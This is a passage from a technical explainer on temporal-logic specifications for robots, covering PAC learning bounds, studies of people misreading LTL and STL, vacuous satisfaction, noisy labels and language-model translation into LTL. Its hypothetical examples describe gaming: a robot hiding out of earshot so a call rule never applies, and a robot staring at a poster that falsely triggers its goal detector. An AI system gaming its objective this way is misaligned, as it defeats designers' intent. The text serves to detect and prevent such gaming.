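3. The robot follows the policy for T steps, and the program updates its estimates of the transition probabilities.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the robot has tried every action that the policy can reach within T steps at least k times.

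With high probability, the resulting policy is within 6ε of the best, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with T and the other quantities.

A designer will rarely know T. Perez and colleagues give an upper limit based on the number of states |S| and the smallest nonzero transition probability p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^|S|)

With p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 18,000 steps for 3 states and about 10²⁷ steps for a 25-cell grid. The second limit is too large to be useful in practice, although the true T may be far smaller.

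### Misread formulas

All these methods assume that the formula expresses what the designer wants. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines how people understand LTL. The research began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first had 90 students write and answer questions, then tested three more groups with the most revealing questions. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

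| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and robot designers have to write them. The most common mistake was to leave out the "always" operator, G. For example, someone who wants "whenever the battery is low, go to the charger" might write low → F charger instead of G(low → F charger). The shorter formula checks the battery only at the first step, so a robot that starts with a full battery satisfies it even if it never recharges.

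The "until" operator also caused trouble. When translating formulas into English, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made at least one mistake that implied "p until q" doesn't require q to happen. Someone with this belief would read ¬B U A as only "don't visit B before A", but it also requires the robot to visit A.

Because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misunderstandings, the error rates are probably higher than for everyday formulas.

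In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can spot a faulty specification before a robot uses it. They showed 62 people games of capture the flag on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average, they answered 45% of questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three answers.

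Participants tended to approve the specifications they saw, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar, so the average mostly reflects beginners with brief training.

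Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications and found that none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Obeying a rule by avoiding it

A robot can satisfy a correctly written rule by making sure that it never applies. "Whenever called, come" is

G(called → F here)

where "here" means that the robot is beside the caller. If nobody ever calls, the formula is true. Suppose that a robot in the hall answers every call in 95% of runs, and that a robot in the basement is out of earshot. The basement robot satisfies the formula in 100% of runs, so the policy with the highest acceptance probability is to hide. This is reward hacking in the usual sense, with the formula as the proxy.

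A run can satisfy an "if" formula simply because the condition never occurs, which engineers call vacuous satisfaction. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a way to detect this in signal temporal logic (STL). For each "if" condition, the program writes a second formula stating that the condition never occurs, such as G ¬called for the condition "called". If a run satisfies both formulas, it satisfied the original vacuously.

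The designer can try to prevent vacuous satisfaction by adding `F called`, which requires at least one call. But the robot could then answer one call and go down to the basement. `G F called` requires calls to keep coming, but a well-behaved robot would violate it whenever people stopped needing the robot. A better specification might require the robot to stay within earshot.

Success rates alone can't reveal whether a policy satisfies its specification vacuously. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) audited policies trained with temporal logic and found some that had equal success probabilities and task returns but differed in how much of the specification ever applied to them. In one comparison, the audit also showed that the map didn't force the robot to avoid the formula's condition, since another route satisfied the formula non-vacuously with the same return.

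Vacuous satisfaction is sometimes acceptable. A robot told to stop whenever a person steps in front of it is right to choose an empty corridor, where the rule never applies. An automatic check can report that a rule never applied, but the designer has to decide whether that was intended.

### Errors in the labels

A formula refers to "goal" and "obstacle", and a real robot relies on a sensor or classifier to detect them. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) criticises reward-machine learning methods for assuming perfect labels, since robot sensors are seldom perfect.

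A wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes a mining robot that must collect gold and take it to a depot. If the robot mistakes another mineral for gold, it may head for the depot and fail the task.

If the same detector supplies the training reward, the robot can learn to exploit its errors. Suppose a delivery robot must satisfy F goal, and a poster on the wall mistakenly triggers the goal detector in 2% of camera frames. If the errors are independent, a robot that watches the poster for 200 frames triggers the detector at least once with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%. A robot that attempts the delivery might succeed in only 90% of runs, so the computed reward favors watching the poster.

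Missed obstacles and false alarms cause different problems. If the obstacle detector can't detect glass, the robot can scrape along glass doors without violating G ¬O. If the detector raises a false alarm in 0.1% of steps, a harmless run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of ending in "Failed". A harmless 100-step run has only a 10% chance, so the robot may choose a shorter route even if it is more dangerous.

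In simulation, the designer can avoid rewarding these errors by taking labels from the simulator's record of where everything is. But the robot must still rely on its sensors outside the simulator.

One remedy is for the robot to track how likely each automaton state is, instead of trusting every label. Suppose 30% of the ore is gold, and the detector reports gold for 90% of real gold and 20% of other ore. After one positive reading, the probability of gold is

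0.3 × 0.9/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

A second positive reading raises it to 0.90 if its errors are independent of the first. The robot can therefore check again before going to the depot. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) similarly defines rewards over beliefs about the reward machine's state. Repeated checks don't help much when the same thing fools the detector each time.

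### Translation by language models

A language model can translate an instruction into LTL, so the user doesn't have to write a formula. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Without examples, it translated 49 (44%) correctly. This figure is a poor guide to what a current robot could achieve, because much stronger models now exist and aerospace requirements are not typical robot instructions.

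GPT-4o missed timing that the text only implied, and it misread "unless" as "not" where the word meant "until". For "stay in the bay unless called", that mistake could produce G(¬called → bay). The robot would then have to be back in the bay the moment the call signal stopped, even if it was halfway to the caller.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gave several models a few examples and found their accuracy high enough to be useful in practice. But on one requirement, the models often reversed the if-then operator. "If the robot is carrying a load, it must drive slowly" should become G(load → slow). The reversed formula, G(slow → load), allows a loaded robot to drive fast. All the models succeeded on another requirement that the researchers had rated hard, because its regular structure mattered more than its apparent complexity.

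Small models can run on the robot itself, and two studies improved them by restricting their output. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Forcing them to write valid LTL and showing them relevant examples generally gave the largest gains in semantic accuracy, especially for models with little knowledge of LTL. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) replaced free text generation with a classifier that answers a fixed set of questions about the instruction. On three benchmarks, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best models that could run locally, using as little as about a tenth of the computing time and energy.

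A robot also has to connect the words in the formula to real objects. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) tests this with 150 instructions in five real environments. It gives separate scores for identifying the right objects, the things to avoid, the spatial relations and the order of events. The separate scores matter because a formula can put events in the right order and still send the robot to the wrong door.

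Restricting a model to valid LTL can't catch a reversed rule, because the reversed formula is also valid. A person could review each translation, and people read formulas better than they write them, but participants in the capture-the-flag study usually approved specifications that allowed a loss. Example runs may help more. Greenman and colleagues suggest that some of their participants would have avoided mistakes if the questions had also asked for one run that satisfied the formula and one that violated it. For the reversed rule, a program could show the user a loaded robot driving fast and ask whether that should be allowed.
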